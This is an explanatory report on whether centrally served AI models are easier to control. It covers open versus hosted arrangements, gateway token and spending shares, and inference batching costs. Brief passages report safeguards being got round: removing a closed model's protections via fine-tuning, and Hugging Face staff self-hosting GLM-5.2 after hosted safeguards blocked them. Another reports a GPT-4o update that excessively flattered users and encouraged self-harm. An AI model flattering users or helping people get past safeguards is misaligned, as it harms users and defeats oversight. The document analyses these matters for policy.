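# Is advanced AI served centrally, and does that make it easier to control?

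## What does it mean to serve an AI model centrally?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a translation or working software. Most people use one through a website or an app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, while the model runs in a data centre. Anyone can download other models from the internet and, with suitable hardware, run them without asking the company that made them. A government that wants to stop some use of AI has more ways to do so when the model runs in a company's data centre than when it runs on a user's laptop. The usual labels, "open" and "closed", describe this difference badly, as following a single request shows.

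### From the screen to the model and back

Suppose a user types a question into an app. The app sends the text, or prompt, to the company that runs the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. A key attached to the request identifies the account to bill. The company's software splits the prompt into tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and the company usually charges by the token. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who runs a model on rented machines pays for the machines by the hour instead.

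The tokens then go to chips that hold the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that at one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The chips combine the prompt with the weights in a long series of multiplications to produce one token, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Unlike training, it doesn't change the weights, so the same file of weights can answer any number of requests, and a copy on another company's machines will do the same job.

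Working services put more software between the user and the model. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where scientists run computing workflows with the help of AI agents. A guard program first scans each prompt for text that could hijack an agent and removes access credentials. A gateway then sends the prompt to a copy of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one of two research clouds. It chooses the copy based on speed and remaining budget, and uses a commercial provider only if that fails. The guard also scans the answer on the way back. The agents see a single model name whichever model is used, and the institution can change the whole policy in one place.

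At each of these stops, somebody could read the request, block it or alter the reply. If the same scientist ran Qwen on a laptop, the only stops would be the ones the scientist chose to install.

### Two questions in one

Whether a model is open or closed depends on who holds its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to the more common "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Control can depend just as much on whose machines run the model, which is a separate question.

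Researchers have for some time distinguished whether a model is open from how people access it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the division between open and closed models with six levels, from fully closed, through staged, hosted and API access, to downloadable and fully open. These levels still describe what a developer offers. Solaiman and colleagues (2025) later distinguished release from access, since a researcher without the chips to run a published model has the file but cannot use it. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) argues that the old contrast between a closed model behind an API and an open one in the customer's data centre is becoming less useful, because companies increasingly buy open-weight models as a hosted service.

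The companies that sell this service are called inference providers. They run models, often ones that other firms developed, and charge for access. Their involvement means there are three arrangements to distinguish.

| Arrangement | Who can see requests | Who can refuse a user | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, hosted | The host, which is the developer or a cloud company under contract to it | The developer and the host | The developer, for all users | The developer, from every service |
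| Open-weight, hosted | The inference provider and any gateway on the way | Each provider, on its own service | Each provider, for its own customers | Each provider, from its own service |
| Open-weight, self-hosted | The user | Nobody, though a landlord can cut off rented servers | The user | Nobody but the user |

A fourth possible combination is unpublished weights on the customer's own hardware. This is a special case because the developer must trust the customer with the weights.

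### Closed and hosted

A developer that hosts its own model has the fullest set of powers over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists these as monitoring usage, limiting how fast a customer sends requests, detecting anomalies, investigating abuse, revoking access, updating the safeguards and discontinuing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have recalled in the same way. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed that access to a closed model can also stop altogether.

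More than one company can run a closed model. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API and through the clouds of Amazon and Google, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. When a cloud company serves a model, it takes over some of the developer's powers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter, so the developer does not see the prompts or the answers.

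Who can see a request to a closed model depends partly on contract terms, which can change within months. Under AWS's *Data retention* as of November 2026, AWS keeps prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. A customer who forbids AWS to keep data cannot ordinarily use these models. Under the same terms, AWS retains nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model on the service. The June version of *Data retention* still provided for AWS to pass customers' data to the developers of certain models.

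The power to refuse a user is divided in the same way. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer from any model on the service for breaking the rules or failing to answer questions about its use. That customer could still apply to Anthropic or Google for access to Claude. To exclude someone from Claude altogether, all the hosts must act together, and Anthropic is best placed to require that of them.

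Keeping a model centrally served depends on keeping its weights secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they judge that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would have everything that someone who downloads an open-weight model has.

### Open-weight and hosted

To the user, an open-weight model hosted by a company looks much like a closed one. The request travels through an API to a data centre, and the operator can log, filter or refuse it. But there are more possible operators, because any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes. These companies range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, and a customer refused by one can take the same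 request to another.

Hosts also differ in how they use their powers. AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days to check it for abuse, but its published abuse-detection rules exempt OpenAI's open-weight models from this. AWS runs both kinds of model on the same machines, so it could monitor the open-weight traffic in the same way.

The developer no longer controls the model's behaviour. It can publish an improved version, but each host decides whether to adopt it. A host can also change the model by compressing the weights to save memory, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. A customer who picks a model by name may therefore get slightly different models from different hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats these differences as something to measure from outside, and cites earlier work that used statistical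 tests to check which model an API was serving.

A developer can open a closed model by publishing its weights, but it cannot close the model again. When the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this sequence as good practice. Z.AI helped write the framework, so it is partly endorsing its own release, but the sequence is sensible because Z.AI could have reversed every step before the last.

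### Open-weight and self-hosted

Without central serving, the user, who may be a person or a company, runs the model on hardware they administer. Small models can run on a laptop or phone, while large ones need a rack of servers. Prompts can stay on the premises. The version stays the same until the user replaces it, and no outside filter screens the prompts or answers.

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, wanted help analysing an attack in which AI agents had broken into the company's systems, but the safeguards on the leading hosted models blocked their requests. According to the Manhattan Institute, they finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. They could get round the safeguards because a capable model was available as a file, and an attacker with the same hardware could have done so too.

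A user can self-host a model on rented hardware. Solaiman and colleagues use "local hosting" for a model on the user's own machines and let "self-hosting" include servers that the user rents from a cloud company and runs independently. The user then decides what the model does and who may use it. Unlike an inference provider, the cloud company usually does not handle individual prompts, but it knows who pays for which machines and can close the account.

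Some researchers want governments to use that position. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do. Those proposals were meant to cover a few large customers who train models for weeks at a time. Ansari observes that inference is harder to supervise because it consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs.

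*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the local-inference program llama.cpp, points out that people who run a model on their own laptop still depend on the sites that distribute weights, the file formats and the software that loads them. These dependencies matter most before the download, because afterwards the user has a working copy that the site has no control over.

### What "controllable" means

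Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. That definition suits an engineer working on a system, but it leaves out the system's users, who are the target of most attempts to restrict AI. In what follows, control means four abilities.

Control over an AI model can involve four abilities. The first is withdrawing the model so that nobody can use it any longer. The second is excluding a person, company or country while others keep their access. The third is observing who asks the model for what. The fourth is changing what the model will do for people who already have it, through new weights or through filters around the model.

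In practice, a company can have one of these abilities without the others. Anthropic can change Claude on Amazon's cloud but cannot read the prompts there. An inference provider can observe all the traffic to an open-weight model on its own service but cannot withdraw the model from use elsewhere. Asking whether a model is controllable is therefore of little use without specifying which ability is meant, who has it and how many copies it affects.

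Serving a model centrally gives its developer ways to control it, but the developer may not use them well. Users trick closed models into breaking their rules, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own paid fine-tuning service. The developer could at least detect such an attack and cut off the account, but it can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* lists developers' inability to monitor use and to rescind access among the defining properties of open-weight models.

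File sharing and encryption software posed a similar problem earlier. In each case, somebody wanted to restrict something that people could copy perfectly at almost no cost and use on an ordinary home computer. Model weights are as easy to copy as any other file of their size, but they can be much harder to run. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and skill that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They concede that one such actor can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

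The comparison therefore has to determine whether the cost of running a model whose weights are public keeps enough people dependent on hosts to preserve any of the four abilities, or whether a single free copy is enough to end control.

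## How much AI use runs through a few hosted services?

No one has measured total AI use. Companies that run models choose which figures to publish and in what units, and people who run models on their own laptops don't report their use. The available counts of users, counts of tokens and estimates of spending each cover a different part of the market. Depending on the measure, a few American companies either account for nearly all AI use or have already lost most of it to open-weight models that anyone may host.

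### Users, tokens and money

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, which is the clearest sign of how many people centrally served AI reaches. The figure is a poor measure of how much they use it, because a weekly user may have asked for one recipe or worked with the model all day.

Google publishes token counts instead. In May 2026 it put its total at 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) a month. The objection to such figures is that they measure computing effort more than use. They include the prompt, the answer and any reasoning the model writes out before answering. An agent, a program in which a model works through a task by calling other software, multiplies the count because it calls the model again after each step, usually with the history of the task attached.

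Vercel, which helps developers build and run web applications, operates a gateway that passes requests on to hundreds of models and counts them. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) reports that 22.2% of requests in April 2026 ended with the model calling a tool, and that those requests carried 58.9% of the tokens. A new model can also raise the token count. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor K2.5, because customers gave it long agent tasks from the start.

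Tokens are a rough measure even of computing effort. Hosts cache text that customers send repeatedly, which means they keep its processed form and can read it again with little work. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens on its own service, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). On the gateway OpenRouter, the input price for one DeepSeek model had fallen to about one cent per million tokens by early December, which DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* attributes to heavy caching and competition between hosts. A gap that wide suggests that much of the input was text the hosts had already processed.

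The number of people who use a service can be a poor guide to how many tokens it handles, as a rough calculation shows. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users sends 20 messages a week and each exchange takes 1,000 tokens, ChatGPT handles 24 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter, a gateway that most ChatGPT users have probably never used, handled 210 trillion in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The message figures are assumptions, and long conversations would raise ChatGPT's total, but OpenRouter's would still be higher if ChatGPT's were five times this estimate.

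Measuring use by spending gives more weight to the tokens that customers pay most for, but it leaves out free use, which can be large. In the week of 19–25 October, the third most-used model on OpenRouter was a free version of M3.1 Flash from the Chinese developer MiniMax, with 13.7 trillion tokens, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. Those tokens were 7% of OpenRouter's traffic that week.

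How best to measure AI use depends on what someone wants to control. A company that wants to exclude people has to vet account holders, so the number of users matters. Token counts are more informative if the worry is that automated work could continue after a provider withdrew its model. Spending indicates how much customers would give up to stay with a particular model, and so how much influence its developer has over them.

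### The position at the end of 2025

In 2025 closed models led open ones by every measure of use. The largest study of the year, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), came from OpenRouter itself and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The researchers could see the model, provider, time and number of tokens for each request, but not the text of the prompt or answer. They classed a model as open if its weights were public.

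Open-weight models reached about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Over the year, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% and those from the rest of the world 13.7%. Use jumped whenever a strong open model such as DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 appeared, and it stayed up after the first weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues took the lasting increase as a sign of production use rather than curiosity. They described the market as having reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%, but that equilibrium lasted a few months.

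Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also used data from a gateway, one with about 1% of the market. They found that closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, which left open models with 20% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. These shares imply that customers paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, even though they used closed models for most of their tokens.

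Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, surveyed companies instead of counting traffic. It estimated open models' share of enterprise use at 13% and, later in the year, at 11%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which stands to gain if buyers believe that large companies prefer closed models, but that interest doesn't have to explain the low figures. A large company can buy AI under contract from a developer or through its existing cloud provider, and neither kind of purchase goes through a gateway like OpenRouter. Menlo's surveys and OpenRouter's records could therefore both be accurate for different customers.

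### The reversal of 2026

On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models went from a small minority of the tokens to a large majority within five months.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | about 71% | about 23% |

The figures up to July come from Vercel's own reports, including *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), which also quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announcing that open-weight models took a record 62% of tokens on 22 August. The September figures come from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA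 más adoptado de Vercel* (2026) gives nearly the same ones: over 70% of tokens and close to 25% of spending.

Much of the early shift was from one cheap hosted model to another. In April, Google had nearly 40% of the gateway's tokens, largely because of its inexpensive Gemini Flash, and DeepSeek had less than 1%. By July, DeepSeek had a quarter and Google had 11%. Vercel attributes the change mainly to consumer apps. Among personal assistants, Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in one month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Almost none of the gateway's spending shifted as a result, because neither model costs much. Anthropic received 65.1% of July's spending with 30% of the tokens. In coding agents, the gateway's largest use by tokens, Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending, while DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens.

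Vercel attributes all of July's rise in open-weight spending to the latest models from Moonshot and Z.ai, chiefly Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. These models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's and do some of the long, difficult work that customers used to give to closed models. Their growth bears more directly on control than DeepSeek's does, because a developer of closed models loses more influence when customers find a substitute for the work they were willing to pay for than when they move their cheapest tasks elsewhere. A customer whom the developer refuses to serve can then use the substitute.

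Models outside the open-weight group handled more traffic in July than in June, even though their share of the gateway's volume fell from 71% to 64%. Total volume grew by 59%, so if June's volume was 100, these models handled 71 in June and about 102 (64% of 159) in July, an increase of more than 40%. Cadena 3 reports a similar pattern in spending, with spending on the frontier developers rising tenfold even as their share of the total shrank.

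The price difference has also persisted. Vaughan-Nichols calculated from the August shares that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open model, and the September shares give a ratio of about eight. Some of this gap reflects the kind of model as much as whether its weights are open, since closed developers also sell cheap models. Among OpenAI's models on the gateway, the two expensive ones, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of the tokens and 71% of the spending in mid-September, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

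OpenRouter moved in the same direction. According to NeuronFeed's summary of its 2026 report on open-source AI, the non-profit Mozilla found that open-weight models had taken the majority of OpenRouter's tokens and that the seven most-used models all had public weights. The gateway handled 127 trillion tokens in the week of 7–13 September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and 210 trillion ten weeks later, an increase of 65%.

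Most news about OpenRouter compares Chinese models with American ones, and these comparisons are easy to misread. For the week of 5–11 October, Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* attributes 86.74 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 18.97 trillion to American ones, which leaves more than a third unattributed. The article also reports that the Chinese total rose by 51% in a week and the American total by 17%, while traffic across the whole gateway grew by under 4%. If the national totals were complete, traffic to all other models would have had to fall by more than a quarter that week. The totals probably cover only the models at the top of the ranking and jump when the list changes. Yicai Global's November figure of 111.16 trillion tokens, for instance, is the total for six Chinese models among the top nine.

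Chinese models had at least half of OpenRouter's tokens in that October week and at least 53% in the week to 22 November. Their lead was much smaller when counted by requests. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that Chinese developers had about 48% of requests in the same October week, against 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. OpenAI alone had 18.6%, although none of its models came near the top of the token ranking. "Chinese" is also an imperfect proxy for "open-weight", because developers elsewhere publish weights too. In 2025, open-weight models from those developers carried slightly more of OpenRouter's traffic than Chinese ones did.

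### What the gateways leave out

Gateways attract customers who want to change models, since a company that has settled on one developer has little reason to use one. Switching models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and the teams that send more than ten million requests a month regularly use about 35 models each. In July, three in four of the busier teams moved at least a tenth of their work from one model to another. Interest in a model falls by half in about six weeks, according to Vercel's November report, as described in TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* points out that this is unsurprising because easy switching is the gateway's main attraction.

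Gateway data leaves out the largest services. Requests typed into the ChatGPT app don't pass through OpenRouter, and neither do those from employees whose firms have contracts with Anthropic. Tomasz Tunguz (2026), a venture investor who tracks OpenRouter's rankings closely, writes that open models are still only a fraction of all inference. Gateway data also leaves out some open-weight use, including by people who use DeepSeek's own app, companies that buy directly from an inference provider, and anyone running a model on their own machine. These omissions could bias the estimate in either direction, but gateway data probably overstates the open-weight share of hosted AI, because the closed services it leaves out include one with more than a billion users.

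Vercel's method errs in the other direction. According to the notes to its July report, Vercel calculates shares of tokens and spending by classifying traffic by provider, and it counts as open-weight only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four laboratories that serve their own models on the gateway. That leaves out Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whoever hosts them. Vercel calls the method conservative, which is fair for the open-weight total. Taken literally, though, the notes also mean that the 29% for June and the 36% for July are traffic to four Chinese companies' own services, so customers were buying open-weight models from their developers much as they would buy closed ones.

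Counting by laboratory could also label some traffic open-weight too early. GLM-5.3's API opened before its weights were published, and tokens served in between would already have counted as open-weight. The effect is probably small, but it arises because the category reflects whether a company usually releases its weights, not whether a given model's weights were public at the time.

Vercel separately counts the customers who use open-weight models, regardless of who hosts them. Even on this broader count, only about one in eight enterprise customers ran one in production in June, when the four laboratories alone took 29% of the tokens. Many of those tokens must have come from a limited number of heavy users, some of them consumer apps outside the enterprise group. Constellation Research notes that the daily share of tokens rose from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August, but a few large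 customers rerouting their traffic could account for much of that increase.

The spending figures are estimates too. Vercel values every request at the developer's published price, because some customers use the gateway with their own API keys and pay the developer directly. Spending by a customer with a negotiated Anthropic discount is therefore counted at full price. Vercel also revises its figures for earlier months. Its July report put the open-weight share for April at 11%, while TechCentral.ie, reporting on the index that covers August, gives 13% for the same month. Neither problem is large enough to account for a rise from about a tenth to seven tenths, but both are reasons not to read much into differences of one or two percentage points.

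Spending data from outside the gateways also show firms moving to cheaper models, though not necessarily to open-weight ones. Ramp, a company whose software manages business spending, sees what American firms pay for AI however they buy it. According to Fortune (2026), Ramp's data show that the effective price of a million tokens fell by about 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. These figures don't establish a move to open-weight models, because firms replacing OpenAI's best model with its cheapest would have the same effect. Vercel saw this kind of shift on its gateway in July, when the small GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI added.

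The gateway shares are good evidence about developers who can switch freely and watch their costs. These developers now send most of their tokens to open-weight models but spend most of their money on closed ones. The shares provide almost no evidence about the far larger number of people who use AI through an app that somebody else has chosen for them.

### The hosts on one scale

Percentages don't show how much AI use they represent, so the published volumes are given here in tokens per month. Two of the largest inference providers are Fireworks, which claims 40 trillion tokens a day, or 1,200 trillion in a 30-day month, and Together AI, which claims 400 trillion a month. Clubic reports more than 100 trillion a month for Vercel's gateway.

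| Operator | Published figure | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.2 quadrillion a month, May 2026 | about 107 |
| Fireworks | 40 trillion a day | 40 |
| OpenRouter | 210 trillion a week, November 2026 | 30 |
| Together AI | 400 trillion a month | about 13 |
| Vercel AI Gateway | over 100 trillion a month, autumn 2026 | over 3 |

Vercel's gateway, the source of the most quoted percentages, is by far the smallest entry. Open-weight models reached 71% of its traffic in September, but that traffic was about a thirtieth the size of Google's in May. OpenRouter is roughly nine times as large as Vercel's gateway, and Google was between three and four times as large as OpenRouter.

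The rows can't be added up to give a market total, because a gateway passes requests on to hosts, and a single request can be counted by both OpenRouter and the provider that answered it. Google's figure is also half a year older than OpenRouter's, a long time in this market. Each developer's software splits text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph produces different counts on different models. Google's total covers its own products as well as its API, including the AI summaries above search results, which many people receive without asking for them. The providers reported their own volumes, and no outside auditor has confirmed them.

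Even with these caveats, the table suggests that hosted open-weight AI is a substantial industry. Fireworks and Together AI claim about 53 trillion tokens a day between them, which is in the same range as Google. But it is hard to conclude from these numbers that open-weight models handle most tokens. Even if every token on the two gateways and at the two providers went to an open-weight model, and no request were counted twice, the four would total about 87 trillion a day, still less than Google's total in May. The true split is unknown because we lack figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would add to the closed side, and for DeepSeek's own service and the Chinese clouds, which would add to the open side.

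### How concentrated models, hosts and spending are

A few models carry much of the traffic at any one time, but their share changes from month to month. Tunguz calculates that six models carried about 80% of OpenRouter's volume in the week of 10 August. He counts only the traffic of models named in the ranking, which omits many small ones, so the six models' share of all traffic was lower. In the October week that Global Times describes, the top five models had 47.9% of all tokens, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone had 24%, or 41 trillion. DonanımHaber reports that by about the start of December the updated version of that model was processing 100 trillion tokens a week, more than the next nine models combined. In late 2025, no single open model had more than about a quarter of even the open-weight traffic.

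A government able to withdraw the leading model could therefore interrupt a large share of the gateway's traffic, though perhaps not for long. The leading model changes often, and customers who already use several models need only redirect their requests. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of tokens in July went through models that had not been available there six months earlier.

There is less evidence on concentration among hosts. OpenRouter worked with more than 60 providers in 2025, and by December 2026 more than 40 of them offered the leading DeepSeek model. Its providers for Claude are Anthropic and a few large cloud companies. But the number of hosts is weak evidence of how traffic divides among them. Vercel's note appears to mean that DeepSeek and three other Chinese laboratories themselves hosted all the open-weight traffic in its summer figures. If so, the developers could observe the requests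 and refuse customers, powers that people often assume a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

They would hold those powers only while customers stayed, because dozens of other hosts offer the same DeepSeek model. The current distribution of traffic is therefore a poor guide to how well a restriction on an open-weight model would work. Restricting a host with 90% of the traffic might achieve little if the other hosts had enough machines to take over. Whether they have enough depends on what it costs to serve a large model well.

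Spending was the most concentrated measure until the autumn. Anthropic took at least 61% of the money spent through Vercel's gateway in every month from December to August, and the four largest American developers together took 95% in June. Clubic, citing Vercel's November index, reports that Anthropic's share had halved since December to about 32%, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to about 15%. TechCentral.ie put Anthropic at 64% in August, so if both figures are right, nearly all of the fall came within about two months. Open-weight models account for some of it. Vercel may also have changed what it counts, since Clubic's report describes record months for image and video models, which would dilute the share of a company that sells neither. Anthropic's dominance of spending appears to have weakened, but it will take more months of data to tell by how much.

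Spending is also concentrated among a few customers. According to Fortune, the top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data account for about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. A developer could therefore check the identity and conduct of the customers behind most of its business income by looking at a small fraction of its accounts. This would be a sensible way to find a company training a rival model on the developer's answers, since that takes a great many requests, but a poor way to find someone with a single harmful project, who may need few requests and spend little. In December, a million tokens of output from the leading open-weight model cost 65 cents on OpenRouter.

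## Why is a large model cheaper to run in a data centre?

An inference provider can sell a million tokens for less than a dollar because it produces tokens for many customers at the same time. Someone who rented the same machine for only their own use would pay roughly thirty times as much per token. When a machine serves one user, its chips spend nearly all their time fetching the model's weights from memory, though a single fetch could serve everyone waiting for a token.

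### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt together. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, processing each token uses every weight. The weights don't fit in the small, fast memory beside a chip's arithmetic units, so the chip must read them from its main memory again at each step.

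A chip takes far longer to read a weight from memory than to use it. Each weight is used in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the limits of Nvidia's H100 chip as 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations and 3.3 trillion bytes read from memory per second. At one byte per weight, the chip could do about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one weight. Serving a single user takes only two operations per weight, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

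Prefill uses the chip much more efficiently. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the chip reads each weight once and uses it 2,000 times, so the speed of its arithmetic is the limit. This helps explain why hosts charge less for input than for output. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its Kimi K3 model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Input that Moonshot has already processed costs 30 cents per million tokens.

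Batching makes decoding more efficient in a similar way. The host groups many users' requests, reads the weights once, and generates the next token of every answer. For each token in a conversation, the model computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. The host stores these in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, and the chips must read all the caches along with the weights at each step.

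### One user and sixty-four

The weights of a dense model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, take up 70 GB. A model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B also stores about 330 kilobytes for each token of context, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes about 1.3 GB. Two H100s have 160 GB of memory between them and can read about 6.7 TB a second. Suppose the pair costs $4 an hour to rent.

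To serve one user, the chips read 71.3 GB per token. This takes 10.6 milliseconds, which allows 94 tokens a second, or about 340,000 an hour. If the chips cost $4 an hour, a million tokens cost about $12. To serve 64 users at once, the chips read 153 GB at each step, which takes a little over twice as long but produces 64 tokens instead of one.

| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens |
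|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 94 | 94 | $11.82 |
| 4 | 75 GB | 89 | 356 | $3.12 |
| 16 | 91 GB | 74 | 1,181 | $0.94 |
| 64 | 153 GB | 44 | 2,799 | $0.40 |

Most of the saving comes with the first 16 users, when the cost falls by 92% and each user loses only about a fifth of the speed.

Real costs would be higher than these. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 75% of its advertised memory speed, which would raise every cost in the table by a third, to about $16 for one user and 53 cents for 64. Fixed delays in starting each calculation and passing results between the chips add a few milliseconds per token. The rent is also only illustrative, based on the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumed in 2025. A different rent would change all the costs by the same proportion, so the cost for one user would still be about thirty times the cost for 64.

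Erdil's fuller model, which includes these delays, suggests that the example is realistic. It estimates that seven H100s running an 8-bit Llama 3 70B can efficiently serve 136 requests at a time, generating 107 tokens a second for each request at 27 cents per million tokens. This is faster and cheaper than the two-chip example, partly because Erdil assumes the use of speculative decoding.

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Erdil calculates that if the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, a host can produce 66% more tokens a second from Llama 3 70B at the same cost per token. Lone users can benefit too, since their arithmetic units are idle most often. A gain of two or three times narrows the thirtyfold gap between one user and many, but doesn't close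 it.

### What limits a batch

Memory for context usually runs out first. After loading the weights, the two chips have 90 GB left, enough for 69 conversations of 4,000 tokens. An agent's conversation can easily reach 32,000 tokens, and only eight of that length fit. The chips then read as much data as for 64 short conversations but produce an eighth of the tokens, so the cost rises to about $3.20 per million tokens. Even with unlimited memory, the cost at 4,000 tokens of context could not fall below about 22 cents per million, because each added user's cache takes more time to read.

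Developers have therefore redesigned their models to store less. DeepSeek-V3 keeps a compressed form of the keys and values, and Erdil calculates that this takes about four times as much arithmetic in that part of the model. Kimi K3 goes further, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), because 69 of its 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size and only the other 24 keep a record that grows with the conversation.

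A host also has to consider how long its customers will wait. Modern serving software can add a new request to a running batch, so the main delay from a larger batch is that everybody's answer arrives more slowly. Erdil found that his model best fitted the speeds and prices that hosts offered if customers valued a token about eight times as much when it arrived twice as fast. A host with such customers will run smaller batches than its memory allows and charge more.

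Arithmetic becomes the limit only in very large batches. By Erdil's formula, an H100 spends as much time calculating as reading weights when it handles about 300 requests at once. Beyond that point, extra users slow everyone down without making tokens cheaper. In the two-chip example, memory for context runs out long before the batch gets that large. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) derives the same pattern for a model's output layer, where the cost per token falls in inverse proportion to the batch size and then levels off.

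### Why the largest models need thousands of users

The largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts. Most of their weights are in separate blocks, called experts, and a small router in each layer picks a few of these for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for any one token, so it needs about as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-weight model. But all 47 billion weights must be in memory, because the next token may use any of the experts.

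Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion per token, choosing 16 of 896 experts in each layer that has them. At 4 bits per weight, the whole model would take 1.4 TB, which needs 18 chips with 80 GB of memory each, before the host stores any context. The true figure is somewhat higher because, according to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot did not compress several parts to 4 bits. Based on the published dimensions, the weights take roughly 1.6 TB, or 20 such chips.

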